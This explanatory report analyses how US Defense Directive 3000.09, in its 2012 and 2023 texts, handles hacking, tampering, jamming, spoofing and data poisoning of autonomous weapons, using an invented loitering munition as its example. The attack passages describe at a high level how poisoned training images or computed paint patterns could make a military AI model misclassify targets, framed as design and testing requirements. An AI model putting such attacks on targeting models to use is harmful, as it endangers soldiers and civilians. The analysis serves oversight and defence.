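# Protection against hacking, tampering and deception in the US directive on autonomous weapons (DoD Directive 3000.09)

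## What is Directive 3000.09, and which weapons need senior approval?

DoD Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the US Department of Defense's policy on weapons that select and attack targets with little or no human input. It sets rules for how the armed services design, test and use these weapons, including how they protect them from hacking, tampering and deception. Senior defense officials must approve some of these weapons twice. The directive does not ban any type of weapon. *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn, 2023) stresses this because people inside and outside the Pentagon have believed that it does.

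Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the original directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), on 21 November 2012. It would have lapsed after ten years unless renewed. Kahn points out that such time limits were routine in the department's directives, though Human Rights Watch took the directive for a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved the replacement, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), on 25 January 2023. It adds a flow chart and an advisory working group, and the trade news site Breaking Defense counts 24 pages, up from 15. An official quoted in the department's own news story, Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), called the new text "a clarification, not a major change".

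The White House has ordered a third version of the directive. Its *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary 90 days to make the update. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the memorandum to 5 June. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still described the update as pending in late July. The rules below are from the 2023 version.

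A directive is an order within the department. Under the Department of War's rulebook for such documents, *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), the secretary or deputy secretary signs a directive of this kind, and it binds the military services, the combatant commands that run operations, and the defense agencies. Rules for the public have to go into the Code of Federal Regulations instead, so the directive affects a weapons manufacturer mainly through its contracts with the military. Congress did not enact the directive, and the department can change it without a vote. However, a law now requires the department to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

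The Department of Defense has had a second name since September 2025. The White House's *Restoring the United States Department of War* (2025) allows "Department of War" and "Secretary of War" as secondary titles. Laws that refer to the Department of Defense keep that name until Congress changes them.

### Who picks the target

The directive sorts weapons by the operator's part in choosing targets. How advanced the software is has no bearing on the category.

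An **autonomous weapon system** is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The Congressional Research Service reported in March 2026 that senior US officials had not publicly confirmed that the country had developed a lethal one, so the best recent example is foreign. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three people at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), relaying an investigation by *The New York Times*, reports that operators directed the drone toward the station and that onboard software then chose what to hit, apparently propane tanks. Investigators inferred this from the wreckage, which held a small Nvidia computer and what looked like visual-recognition software. The example is imperfect because people had already chosen the gas station.

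An **operator-supervised autonomous weapon system** is an autonomous weapon whose operator can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. One example is the US Navy's Phalanx gun. In automatic mode, it detects, tracks and fires on missiles closing on a ship. This happens too fast for a sailor to approve each shot, but the crew can stop the gun.

A **semi-autonomous weapon system** is meant to engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. "Fire and forget" missiles are the standard example. A soldier locks a Javelin anti-tank missile onto a vehicle and fires, and the missile then steers itself. Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may, for example, find and identify possible targets, rank those the operator has selected and time the shot, as long as the operator decides what to attack.

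A "specific target group" is a particular group of targets, such as one formation of enemy tanks, rather than a general class, such as a model of tank. An operator who tells a weapon to attack "tanks" has therefore not selected a target or a specific target group in the directive's sense.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do, but a semi-autonomous weapon by what its makers and users intend it to do, so one piece of hardware may fit both definitions. Tan observes that some weapons technically able to act autonomously are in service as semi-autonomous ones, and that only doctrine and policy keep them in that category. This matters because the semi-autonomous category is the broadest exemption from senior review.

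### The flow chart, with an invented weapon

Suppose the Army wants a loitering munition, a small drone with a warhead that can circle over an area before diving onto a target. This one searches a set area, ten kilometers on a side, for armored vehicles. It carries a camera, a satellite-navigation receiver, a radio link to its operator and an AI model trained to recognize armored vehicles in images. There are two versions with identical hardware. In the operator-picks version, the munition sends back pictures, the operator marks one vehicle, and the munition dives on it. In the munition-picks version, the operator sets the area and a time limit and launches the munition, which then chooses a vehicle and attacks it without further human input.

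The 2023 directive includes a one-page flow chart with four questions for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. If the answer to any of them is "yes", the weapon goes through the ordinary acquisition process.

1. Does an earlier senior approval already cover the weapon, or is its only intended use semi-autonomous?
2. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that defends installations or crewed platforms, such as ships, against attacks that are time-critical or come in overwhelming numbers, and that fires only at materiel (equipment, as opposed to people)?
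3. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that fires only at materiel in order to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels?
4. Does it apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, and only against materiel? An automatic radar jammer would be an example.

Semi-autonomous weapons and the weapons in questions 2 to 4 make up the four exempt categories. The 2012 text had three, and the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is new. It is looser than the other defensive exemption because its clause in the directive does not limit it to time-critical or saturation attacks. A drone boat with a gun that shoots at other drones on its own could qualify, as long as an operator could stop the gun.

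The operator-picks munition needs no senior review. An operator selects every target, so the weapon is semi-autonomous and leaves the chart at question 1. (The Congressional Research Service's primer refers to senior review for "covered autonomous and semi-autonomous systems", which is imprecise because the directive exempts weapons that are only semi-autonomous.) The exemption applies only if the munition has no mode in which it is meant to act autonomously. If the Army added a setting that let the munition select targets itself whenever the radio link failed, the whole weapon would need review.

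The version in which the munition picks the target needs senior review because the answer to all four questions is no. Nobody has approved it before, and "armored vehicles in this area" is a class of targets, not a specific group. It fails questions 2 and 3 because it attacks rather than defends, and question 4 because of its warhead. Giving the operator an abort button would make it an operator-supervised weapon, but it would still need review because both exemptions for supervised weapons are for defense only.

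The chart handles one intermediate case less well. Suppose a commander has seen a particular tank company enter the area and attacks it with the version of the munition that picks its own target. An operator has then selected a specific target group, even though the munition will pick which tank to hit. The directive also counts homing munitions that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous if tactics make it as likely as possible that the seeker will detect only the selected targets. A service that promised to use the munition only in this way could reasonably argue that it needs no senior review, even though the software would be the same as in the version that does.

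### Two approvals, three officials each

Senior review happens twice. Before formal development, three officials must approve the system: the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and the other two decide again. A working group of officials from the Pentagon's policy, legal, testing, AI and military staffs supports the reviewers and advises programs that are unsure whether they need review. If the reviewers do not approve a system, the Pentagon may not develop or field it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

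"Formal development" starts fairly late. For the largest programs, it begins at Milestone B, when a program moves from maturing its technology to engineering a product. For others, it begins after the preliminary design review. The Army could therefore research the version in which the munition picks its targets, and build early prototypes of it, before needing approval from the three officials.

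"Fielding" means putting a weapon into operational use or making it available for that use, however the department bought it. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding, but sending a prototype out for real operations does. The Army therefore could not avoid the second approval by sending fifty munitions to a unit in combat and calling them experimental.

A later version of an approved weapon needs both approvals again if it differs substantially in its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or likely enemy countermeasures. For the version in which the munition picks the target, retraining the AI model to target artillery as well as armor might well require new approvals. They might also be required if an enemy learned to fool the munition, at least if the Army modified it in response. The directive doesn't define "substantially", which leaves a good deal to the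 judgment of the program and its lawyers.

### What binds every weapon

Every weapon the directive covers, autonomous or semi-autonomous, must meet baseline requirements, even if it is exempt from senior review. Designers must allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the US government has deliberately kept flexible. The weapon must finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intends, or else break off or get further input from the operator. It must have anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity suited to the harm that outside interference could cause. The services must test it under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, whichever acquisition route the program takes, and any AI in it must be robust. Operators need training and controls they can readily understand, and lawyers must review the weapon.

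The Army therefore has the same security duties for both versions of the munition. It must protect each against tampering and cyber-attack, and test each against a resourceful enemy. For the munition-picks version, the three senior officials check this work. Before development, they verify that the design addresses the risk of failure and that test plans exist. Before fielding, they verify that the protections are in place and that somebody is monitoring for changes that could undermine them. The ordinary acquisition and testing officials do this checking for the operator-picks version. When a weapon is exempt from senior review, the directive still calls for a written record of that decision, before formal development and again before fielding.

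As written, the directive lets a program that stays out of senior review skip two high-level decisions, either of which could stop it, but still requires nearly all the same engineering. In practice, the lower-level checks may or may not be as thorough.

### What the directive leaves out

Some systems are exempt even from the directive's baseline requirements. The directive does not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities, such as a program that breaks into enemy networks and chooses its own targets there. It also excludes unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and mines, although a mine that goes off when its sensor detects a vehicle is close to what people ordinarily mean by an autonomous weapon.

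The exclusion of unarmed platforms probably matters most for deception. If an unarmed reconnaissance drone finds the armored vehicles and passes their coordinates to the munition, the directive covers the munition but not the drone. An enemy who fooled the drone could still cause a strike on the wrong place. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, but CSIS argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right.

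### The ways an enemy can interfere

*Tampering* is getting into a weapon's hardware or software to alter it, copy it or learn how it works. If one of the Army's munitions landed without exploding, enemy engineers might extract its recognition model and use it to design camouflage that prevents the model from recognizing targets.

*Jamming* drowns out a radio link or a sensor with interfering signals. It would cut the operator-picks version off from the person who chooses its targets. The munition-picks version could carry on without the link, but it might lose satellite navigation.

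*Spoofing* means feeding a system false signals that it accepts as real. Fake navigation signals could shift the munition's search area by several kilometers, perhaps onto friendly troops, without its onboard systems detecting a fault.

*Supply-chain infiltration* happens before the weapon reaches the military. An adversary gets into a company that makes a part or writes some of the code, and plants a flaw to exploit later.

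*Data poisoning* means corrupting the data an AI model learns from. Someone who slipped doctored images into the munition's training set could train the model to classify any vehicle with a certain painted mark as a civilian truck.

The directive lists jamming, spoofing and supply-chain infiltration as possible causes of "failure", but doesn't define them. The 2023 text doesn't mention data poisoning by name, but it defines failure to include any inability of a system to perform as intended, which would cover a munition that misidentified vehicles because of data poisoning.

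## What do the 2012 and 2023 texts require against enemy interference?

Both versions of the directive treat enemy interference as one cause of failure among many. The Department of Defense's 2012 text defines a failure as an "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or an inability to perform as designed. The causes listed in its glossary include human error, coding mistakes, cyber-attack, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, spoofing, decoys and "other enemy countermeasures or actions". The list in the 2023 text differs only in small points of style.

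The list matters because both versions require the armed services to design weapons to minimize the probability and consequences of failures. If the Army's loitering munition dives on an inflatable tank, that is a failure under the directive, even if the munition found the shape it was trained to find. The services therefore have to design against decoys as they would against a faulty fuze.

The word "perceived" widens the definition further. If an enemy convinced American commanders that it had hacked the munition's software, and they withdrew the whole stock, that would arguably count as a failure even if every munition still worked as intended.

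The directive's stated purpose is to prevent failures that end in an unintended engagement, a term the 2023 text also redefined. The 2012 text defined it as force "resulting in damage to persons or objects" that human operators did not intend as targets, while the 2023 text defines it as force "against persons or objects" that "commanders or operators" did not intend as targets. If a spoofed munition attacks a friendly truck and misses, only the 2023 definition covers the attack, because the 2012 wording required damage. Both definitions also include unacceptable collateral damage. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) lists the policy's acknowledgement that failures may happen and lead to unintended engagements as one of its positive elements.

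### The wording side by side

In the table, "tighter" means the 2023 wording puts a heavier duty on the people who build and approve a weapon, and "looser" means a lighter one.

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causes of failure | Include cyber-attack, supply-chain infiltration, jamming, spoofing and decoys | Same list | None |
| What testing and training must achieve | They "will ensure" that weapons work as expected | They "will provide sufficient confidence" that weapons work as expected | Looser |
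| The enemy to plan for | "adaptive adversaries" | "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures" | Mixed |
| Hostile access | "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties" | "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system" | Tighter |
| Protections in the design | Appropriate "safeties, anti-tamper mechanisms, and information assurance" | Appropriate "system safety, anti-tamper mechanisms, and cybersecurity"; the services must also design for "cyber survivability" and "operational resilience" | Tighter |
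| Meaning of "minimize" | No definition | Reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives" | Looser |
| Reviewers' test of the protections | They minimize the "probability or consequences" of failures | They minimize the "probability and consequences" of failures | Tighter |
| AI | No clause | Robust AI, so that the weapon is resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing" | Tighter |
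| Cyber testing | No separate clause | Repeated testing to verify that the weapon is "resilient and survivable in contested cyberspace" | Tighter |
| Retesting after changes | A regression test of the software | "Appropriate" testing, with the "best-available" methods | Looser |
| After fielding | No monitoring clause | Monitoring for changes that call for new tests | Tighter |
| Correction | No clause | Proof that the services can reprogram the weapon quickly | Tighter |
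| New countermeasures | No clause | New senior review of a modified weapon if expected countermeasures differ substantially | Tighter |
| Oversight of standards | One under secretary oversees their "establishment and enforcement", including those for anti-tamper | Another oversees the "establishment" of testing and safety standards; no mention of enforcement or anti-tamper | Looser |
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms may not pick new targets | No such rule | Looser |

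Two of the looser rows, the standard of proof ("sufficient confidence") and the tolerable level of risk ("acceptable levels"), determine how far a program has to go in meeting most of the others. Counting rows is therefore a poor guide, even though the tighter rows outnumber the looser ones.

The Department of Defense amended the directive on 8 May 2017 without changing its substance. According to the amendment's summary, the changes updated titles and references. As a result, the clause on "information assurance" cited an instruction called "Cybersecurity".

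The 2023 text replaces "shall" with "will" throughout, but the change probably means little. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) notes the change and reports an official's explanation that it was about style, not intent. That explanation is plausible because the 2012 text already used both words for duties.

### From "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

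Under the 2012 text, testing, training and doctrine together "will ensure" that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The 2023 text replaces "will ensure" with "will provide sufficient confidence". In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), Paul Scharre calls this "a softer requirement". He led the Pentagon working group that drafted the 2012 directive and later joined the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

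The new wording is softer, but the old wording required more than any test can show. Suppose the Army flies its munition against decoys 300 times and it never attacks one. If those flights were a fair sample of what the munition would meet in war, the Army could be 95% confident that the true failure rate was below about 1%. More flights without a failure would lower that limit, but never to zero. The flights are also not a fair sample, because a real enemy will look for a decoy that the Army did not try.

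The 2023 text replaces an impossible standard with one that programs can meet, but it gives no figure for "sufficient". It does require the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. Scharre expects this work to help answer how safe and reliable a weapon needs to be before officials approve it. Without such a threshold for a given type of weapon, the approving officials judge for themselves whether confidence is sufficient.

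The revisers did not make this change throughout the 2023 text. Its section on testing still opens with the aim "to ensure" that weapons work as expected against "adaptive adversaries", without the phrase about realistic countermeasures. A tester who wanted a harder trial could cite that passage, and a program manager who objected could cite the softer one.

### Which enemy, and what kind of interference

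The phrase "taking realistic and practicable countermeasures" now gives testers a clearer basis for demanding that somebody jam the munition's satellite navigation or park plywood tanks in its search area. A test plan could mention an "adaptive adversary" without saying what the adversary does, but an adversary who takes countermeasures has to act. The phrase also allows a program to decline to protect against a countermeasure on the ground that no enemy could realistically use it.

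That line depends partly on the weapon's other protections. For example, an enemy might compute a paint pattern that hides tanks from the munition's recognition model, which is much easier with a copy of the model. If the anti-tamper design keeps the model secret even after an enemy recovers an unexploded munition, the Army can argue that the attack isn't practicable. Otherwise that argument fails, and the munition has to cope with the paint as well. The line also moves over time, since an attack that needs a well-funded laboratory when the munition is designed may need only a laptop by the time it is fielded.

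The change from "loss of control" to "interfering with the operation" tightens the requirement more clearly. An enemy who jams the munition's receiver or shifts its search area with false navigation signals has not taken control of it. The 2012 text counted jamming and spoofing as causes of failure, but its clause on how strong the anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity must be counted only two kinds of harm, unintended engagements and loss of control. The 2023 clause brings in harm from any interference by unauthorized parties, which would seem to include the harm done when jamming stops a munition from attacking enemy tanks.

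Neither phrase fits deception by camouflage very well. An enemy that paints its own tanks is an unauthorized party, but it is arguable whether the paint counts as "interfering with the operation" of an American munition. Camouflage fits more easily under the definition of failure, which mentions decoys and "other enemy countermeasures".

The 2012 text limited only the time in which a weapon must complete its engagements, and the 2023 text added a limit on area. Scharre reads this to mean that the department cannot field autonomous weapons "unbounded in time and geography". The area limit should contain some of the damage from interference, because an affected munition must still stop at the edge of its area. Spoofing weakens that protection, because a munition that has accepted false navigation signals will put the boundary in the wrong place.

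### What the 2023 text added

**Robust AI.** When a weapon contains AI, the services must now design it to be "resilient in real-world settings and against adversarial attacks and spoofing". The 2012 text did not mention AI. The directive refers readers to the department's strategy for responsible AI for the meaning of "robust AI".

The corresponding test clause is narrower than the design clause. Testers must verify that the AI is "robust according to design requirements", so they measure it against the program's own requirements. If the Army's requirements covered camouflage nets and smoke but not computed paint patterns, a munition could pass this test without being tested against such a pattern. A tester could still object under the broader clauses on adversarial attacks and realistic countermeasures. The strength of the test therefore depends largely on who writes the requirements, and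 the directive gives several officials a role in that. The under secretary for research and engineering and the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, a post that did not exist in 2012, must work together on "concrete, testable requirements" for the department's AI principles. One of those principles, "reliable", calls for testing an AI system's security throughout its life, within its defined uses.

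**Repeated cyber testing.** The 2012 text required "rigorous" checks of hardware and software but had no clause on testing by cyber-attack. The 2023 text requires more than one round of cyber testing, whichever acquisition route a program takes. Scharre notes that this covers weapons that the secretary's staff would not normally oversee. The tests are required even if the weapon's requirements lack a "survivability Key Performance Parameter", a threshold for surviving attack that the weapon must meet.

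**Auditable data.** The technologies and data sources in a weapon must be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Scharre connects this requirement with deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, whose results are often hard to explain. The requirement could also help against data poisoning, though the directive doesn't make that connection. If the Army records where each training image came from, an auditor who finds a doctored image can look for others from the same supplier.

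**Monitoring after fielding.** The services must watch for changes in a weapon's design or surroundings that call for new tests, to keep "sufficient confidence" that it will "resist interference by unauthorized parties". Before fielding, reviewers must verify that the monitoring covers the weapon's data inputs and how troops use it. Scharre sees the monitoring duties as a response to the brittleness of AI, its tendency to fail in conditions its engineers did not prepare it for.

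Monitoring a loitering munition would be hard. A successful attack destroys the camera along with the target, and a jammed munition can't send back its footage. If an enemy repainted its vehicles and the munition began to miss them, the Army might notice only because fewer vehicles were being destroyed. The directive leaves the standards for collecting data after fielding to the operational test office.

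Testers must confirm that the services can rapidly reprogram a weapon's "autonomy algorithms" on new data. Before fielding, tests must show that this is fast enough for "timely correction of any unintended system behaviors", though the directive sets no limit in hours or days. This may be the most useful of the 2023 additions against an enemy who adapts, because it requires a way to recover when deception succeeds.

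Reprogramming also creates a new route for attack. An enemy would like to use any channel through which the Army can quickly load new software into thousands of munitions, so that channel needs strong protection. The 2023 text puts the duty to reprogram next to the duty to resist interference but does not discuss the tension between them.

A related change in 2023 made software updates easier. The 2012 text required a regression test after any change that followed initial operational testing. In a regression test, engineers rerun earlier tests on the new software to see whether anything has broken. The 2023 text requires "appropriate" testing with the "best-available" means. It also lets the operational test office direct further tests of each new operating state, such as a mode in which the munition flies on after losing satellite navigation. Scharre welcomes this flexibility because the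 technology changes fast. A fixed list of methods would have become outdated, but the 2023 text also removed a minimum test requirement that applied to every software change.

The 2023 text added a rule that a substantially changed weapon needs both senior approvals again, including when the expected enemy countermeasures differ. The 2012 text did not address whether a weapon kept its approval after such a change. Scharre calls the new paragraph "particularly consequential" because it requires a second approval and sets out which kinds of change call for one.

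However, the rule applies only to modified weapons. If an enemy learns to fool the approved munition and the Army rewrites the software in response, the Army may have to go through senior review again. The paragraph on new reviews does not apply if the Army leaves the munition as it is. The monitoring clause still obliges the Army to identify and address the change, but it leads to more testing, not another decision by the three officials. A service in a hurry would have some reason to describe its changes as minor.

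### How much protection is "appropriate"?

In both versions, the central clause on protection requires anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity for a weapon's hardware and software. These must be "appropriate" and "consistent with the potential consequences" of an unintended engagement or of hostile interference.

Together, the qualifiers set a sliding scale of protection. A hand-launched drone with a small explosive charge might need fairly modest protection. An uncrewed ship with dozens of long-range missiles would need far more, because an enemy who got into its systems could do much greater damage. A single fixed standard would either make small drones too expensive to use or leave the ship underprotected, so some kind of scale is hard to avoid.

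Going by the wording, a program cannot justify weak protection by arguing that an attack is unlikely. The required protection depends on *potential* consequences, which are the same for an improbable hijacking of the ship as for a probable one. It also does not depend on the value of the secrets inside a weapon. Anti-tamper engineering often exists to keep an enemy from copying technology, but this clause requires it to match the harm from a misdirected or disrupted weapon.

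The directive does not specify whether a program should estimate the consequences of interference for one weapon or for all of them together. One loitering munition can destroy one vehicle, but if the Army owns 5,000 with identical software, an enemy who finds one flaw may be able to exploit it in all of them. Estimating per munition would lead to light protection, much less than estimating for the whole stock would. Estimating for the whole stock seems the better reading, because the clause concerns the consequences of interference, and interference with shared software can affect every copy.

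The scale's weakness is that the directive's own clause sets no minimum protection for every weapon, although the other department standards it cites supply much of the detail. A reviewer who thinks a weapon's cybersecurity is too weak has to show that the potential consequences justify more, and the program will usually have made the first estimate of those consequences.

The 2012 review checklists required protections to minimize the "probability *or* consequences" of failures, and the 2023 checklists changed "or" to "and". Read literally, the 2012 wording let a program meet the requirement by limiting the damage from a hijacked munition, for instance with a smaller warhead, without making hijacking less likely. The new wording is stricter, though the revisers may only have been removing an inconsistency, since other passages of the 2012 text already had "and".

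### What "acceptable levels" permits

The 2012 text did not define "minimize", so a strict reader could have taken it to mean that a program must keep reducing the risk of failure as long as any further reduction was practicable. Under the 2023 glossary, a program has to reduce the likelihood and harm of unintended engagements only "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not to "the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". Scharre interprets this to mean that "Zero failures is not expected."

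A munition that never engages targets will never attack the wrong vehicle, but no army would buy it. Many designs lie between that munition and one whose risk is merely acceptable, and the sentence is little help in choosing among them.

In a hypothetical case, decoys and disguises cause the munition to hit four vehicles it should have left alone in every 100 dives. A second sensor would reduce that number to one, but would also make the munition pass up a fifth of the real tanks. On the strict reading of the 2012 text, the Army would have had to add the sensor, or at least explain why it was impracticable. Under the 2023 text, the Army could accept the four mistaken hits on the grounds that passing up so many tanks would defeat the mission.

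The sentence doesn't specify who decides what is acceptable. For a weapon under senior review, the three officials in effect decide when they approve it. For an exempt weapon, people in the ordinary acquisition chain decide, and they may also be responsible for delivering the weapon on time.

The department probably worked this way before 2023, since every weapon carries some risk and it kept buying weapons. In practice, the sentence affects arguments inside the Pentagon. A tester who objects to a design must now show that the remaining risk is unacceptable, not just that a safer design was possible.

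The sentence also narrows what a program has to minimize. In 2012, the services had to minimize failures that might lead to unintended engagements or to "loss of control of the system". The 2023 definition measures success by unintended engagements alone. If an enemy hijacks a munition and lands it intact for study, it has attacked nobody, so the duty to minimize failures hardly applies. A separate clause still requires the program to design against such interference, but it asks for "appropriate" protection, whereas the 2012 text also required the program to make the risk of losing control as small as it could.

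### What the senior reviewers must verify

For weapons that need senior review, the directive turns these duties into two checklists. Before formal development, the three officials must verify that:

- the design allows commanders and operators appropriate judgment over the use of force, in the way the military plans to use the weapon;
- the design keeps engagements within the intended time and area;
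- the design and the plan for its use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets;
- the design, including its anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity, addresses and minimizes the probability and consequences of failures;
- plans exist for testing the weapon under realistic conditions, including "possible adversary actions", to a standard that fits the potential harm;
- plans exist for keeping any AI consistent with the department's AI principles and strategy;
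- lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

At this point the reviewers are mostly judging documents, because the weapon may exist only as drawings and prototypes. They can check whether the munition's designers have considered a captured model or a spoofed receiver, but not whether the defenses work. The item on risks to non-targets is new, and Scharre considers it important because much of the concern about autonomous weapons is that they will attack the wrong thing.

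Before fielding, the reviewers must verify that:

- demonstrations have shown that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgment and use the weapon lawfully;
- the services have implemented the anti-tamper, cybersecurity, cyber survivability and resilience measures, and a monitoring regime is in place;
- tests assess the weapon's performance under realistic conditions, again including possible enemy action;
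- tests have demonstrated that the services can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behavior;
- training and doctrine explain what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions;
- operators can readily understand the controls, see the system's status, and switch functions on and off;
- the use of any AI is consistent with the department's AI principles and strategy;
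- lawyers have completed their full review.

The checklist's item on enemy action requires tests to "assess" how the weapon performs but sets no score that it must reach, while the item on reprogramming requires a successful demonstration. Read alone, the item on enemy action would allow a munition that testers had fooled in half its trials to go forward. The three officials could still refuse it, and the general policy requires "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works against an adapting enemy, but they would have to judge the results without a pass mark. The 2012 checklist didn't set one either.

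Under the 2012 text, reviewers "shall ensure" that each item is true, while under the 2023 text they "will verify" it. "Verify" is a weaker requirement, but it more accurately describes what three officials can do by reviewing evidence. The 2012 text also made one under secretary responsible for overseeing the "establishment and enforcement" of standards, including those for anti-tamper mechanisms. In the 2023 text, the under secretary for research and engineering oversees the establishment of standards for testing, safety and reliability, while the chief digital and AI officer monitors cybersecurity. The directive no longer names an official to enforce anti-tamper standards, though other department rules may do so.

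### What the drafters said they were doing

In 2012, the Pentagon presented the directive as a set of conditions for building autonomous weapons and denied that it was meant to hold them back. *DoD issues new directive on use of autonomous drones* (2013), published in the trade and research journal *Industrial Robot*, quotes David Ochmanek, then a deputy assistant secretary of defense, calling the policy "flexible". He said that anyone who wanted approval would face a rigorous review and have to show that the hardware and software had been rigorously tested.

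The drafting took 18 months and involved the Joint Staff, the services, and the department's lawyers, acquisition officials and researchers. Ochmanek said that no program then under way would produce an autonomous weapon, and described the directive as "for once, out ahead of events". The Federation of American Scientists noted that the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had urged the department that summer to use autonomy "more aggressively".

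Another official who worked on the 2012 text said the department did not want to build a machine that had to decide which of two cars to attack when one carried an ally and the other an enemy. The official said that machines would have no advantage there. The drafters thus seem to have expected the military to keep autonomous weapons to easier problems. Deception makes that harder, because an enemy who disguises a tank as a truck, or parks it among trucks, can turn an easy problem into a hard one after the weapon is in the air.

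Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense. He wanted to bring in the department's newer AI policies and make the language clearer, so that people inside and outside the Pentagon would understand the directive in the same way. A year earlier, in FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*, he had pointed out that the 2012 text was older than the Pentagon's AI center and its ethical principles for AI. The clause on robust AI probably came from the effort to include newer policies, since it cites the strategy that puts those principles into practice.

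In these remarks, neither Ochmanek nor Horowitz singled out hacking or deception as a reason for the directive. Protection against interference seems to have been included as part of a broader effort to make weapons do what their commanders intend. That fits the text, which lists jamming and spoofing alongside coding errors and confusing controls.

Outside readers disagreed about the 2023 revision. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, read it as an attempt to ease autonomous weapons into the arsenal. Human Rights Watch thought it showed that the department was serious about having policies and processes, but called it an inadequate response to the risks, including security risks. The experts in Breaking Defense (2023) found no major new limits, but thought a vague review process had become workable. The clauses on interference partly support each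 view. The revision adds duties on AI, cyber testing and monitoring, and a program that carries them out has a clearer path to approval than it had in 2012.

In a 2025 interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Scharre said that even when American systems do well in tests, "we don't know what the enemy is going to do" or how the systems might interact with the enemy. That doubt applies to both texts. Scharre thought autonomous weapons might still be fine for some battlefield uses, but wanted people to keep control wherever a mistake could escalate a conflict.

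## What must a program do to meet the anti-tamper and cybersecurity clauses?

Directive 3000.09 has few technical standards of its own. Where it requires anti-tamper mechanisms or cybersecurity, it usually refers the program to another rule for the details. The Department of Defense's 2023 text cites five such rules: DoDI 8500.01 on cybersecurity, DoDI 5000.83 on protecting technology, DoDI 5000.89 on testing, the safety standard MIL-STD-882E, and the manual of the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), the process through which the Pentagon used to approve requirements for new weapons. ("DoDI" stands for a Department of Defense instruction, and "DoDD" for a directive.)

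These rules require a program to look for risks, reduce them and record what remains. An official then decides whether to accept the remaining risks. For the most part, the rules don't give a figure for how good the protection has to be.

### Anti-tamper is mainly for captured weapons

The Department of Defense's main rule on anti-tamper applies even though Directive 3000.09 doesn't cite it. *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (DoDD 5200.47E, 2015) covers every program whose finished product contains "critical program information". A companion instruction, DoDI 5200.39, defines this as the parts of a capability that give US forces a technical advantage and whose compromise would undermine that advantage. They can be algorithms or specific pieces of hardware. In the Army's loitering munition, the model trained to recognize armored vehicles would probably qualify, while a camera that anyone can buy would not.

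The service that owns the weapon decides how much protection it needs, based on what would happen if an enemy obtained the critical information and how exposed the weapon will be. A loitering munition is very exposed because it flies over enemy ground, and some munitions will land without exploding. The Army might therefore encrypt the recognition model and keep the key in a chip that erases it when somebody opens the case.

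The program describes these protections in an anti-tamper plan. Evaluators from the same service but outside the program then check whether the protections meet the requirements. The Secretary of the Air Force, who manages anti-tamper for the whole department, writes the guidelines for these evaluations. The Air Force also compares plans across the services, because protecting a technology in one service does little good if another leaves it exposed.

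This is fairly close to a pass mark, because the evaluators check the weapon against set requirements. However, the public text doesn't give the required levels, and the service determines what its program needs. The rule also calls for anti-tamper only "when warranted". A drone made from commercial parts and open-source software may contain no critical program information, in which case DoDD 5200.47E requires no anti-tamper measures. The clause in Directive 3000.09 still applies to that drone, but the program would have to work out for itself what "appropriate" anti-tamper means.

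Anti-tamper is officially defined as engineering "intended to prevent or delay exploitation" of critical program information. It mainly addresses an enemy who has physical access to the hardware. A chip that erases its key when somebody drills into it does not stop an enemy who takes over the radio link of a munition in flight, because that enemy has not opened the hardware.

The two threats are connected, though, because engineers who take apart one unexploded munition may find a software flaw or an encryption key that works against the next hundred in the air. Delaying them helps protect keys. If extracting a key takes the enemy a year and the Army changes its keys every month, the stolen key is useless. A software flaw, however, can be exploited until somebody fixes it.

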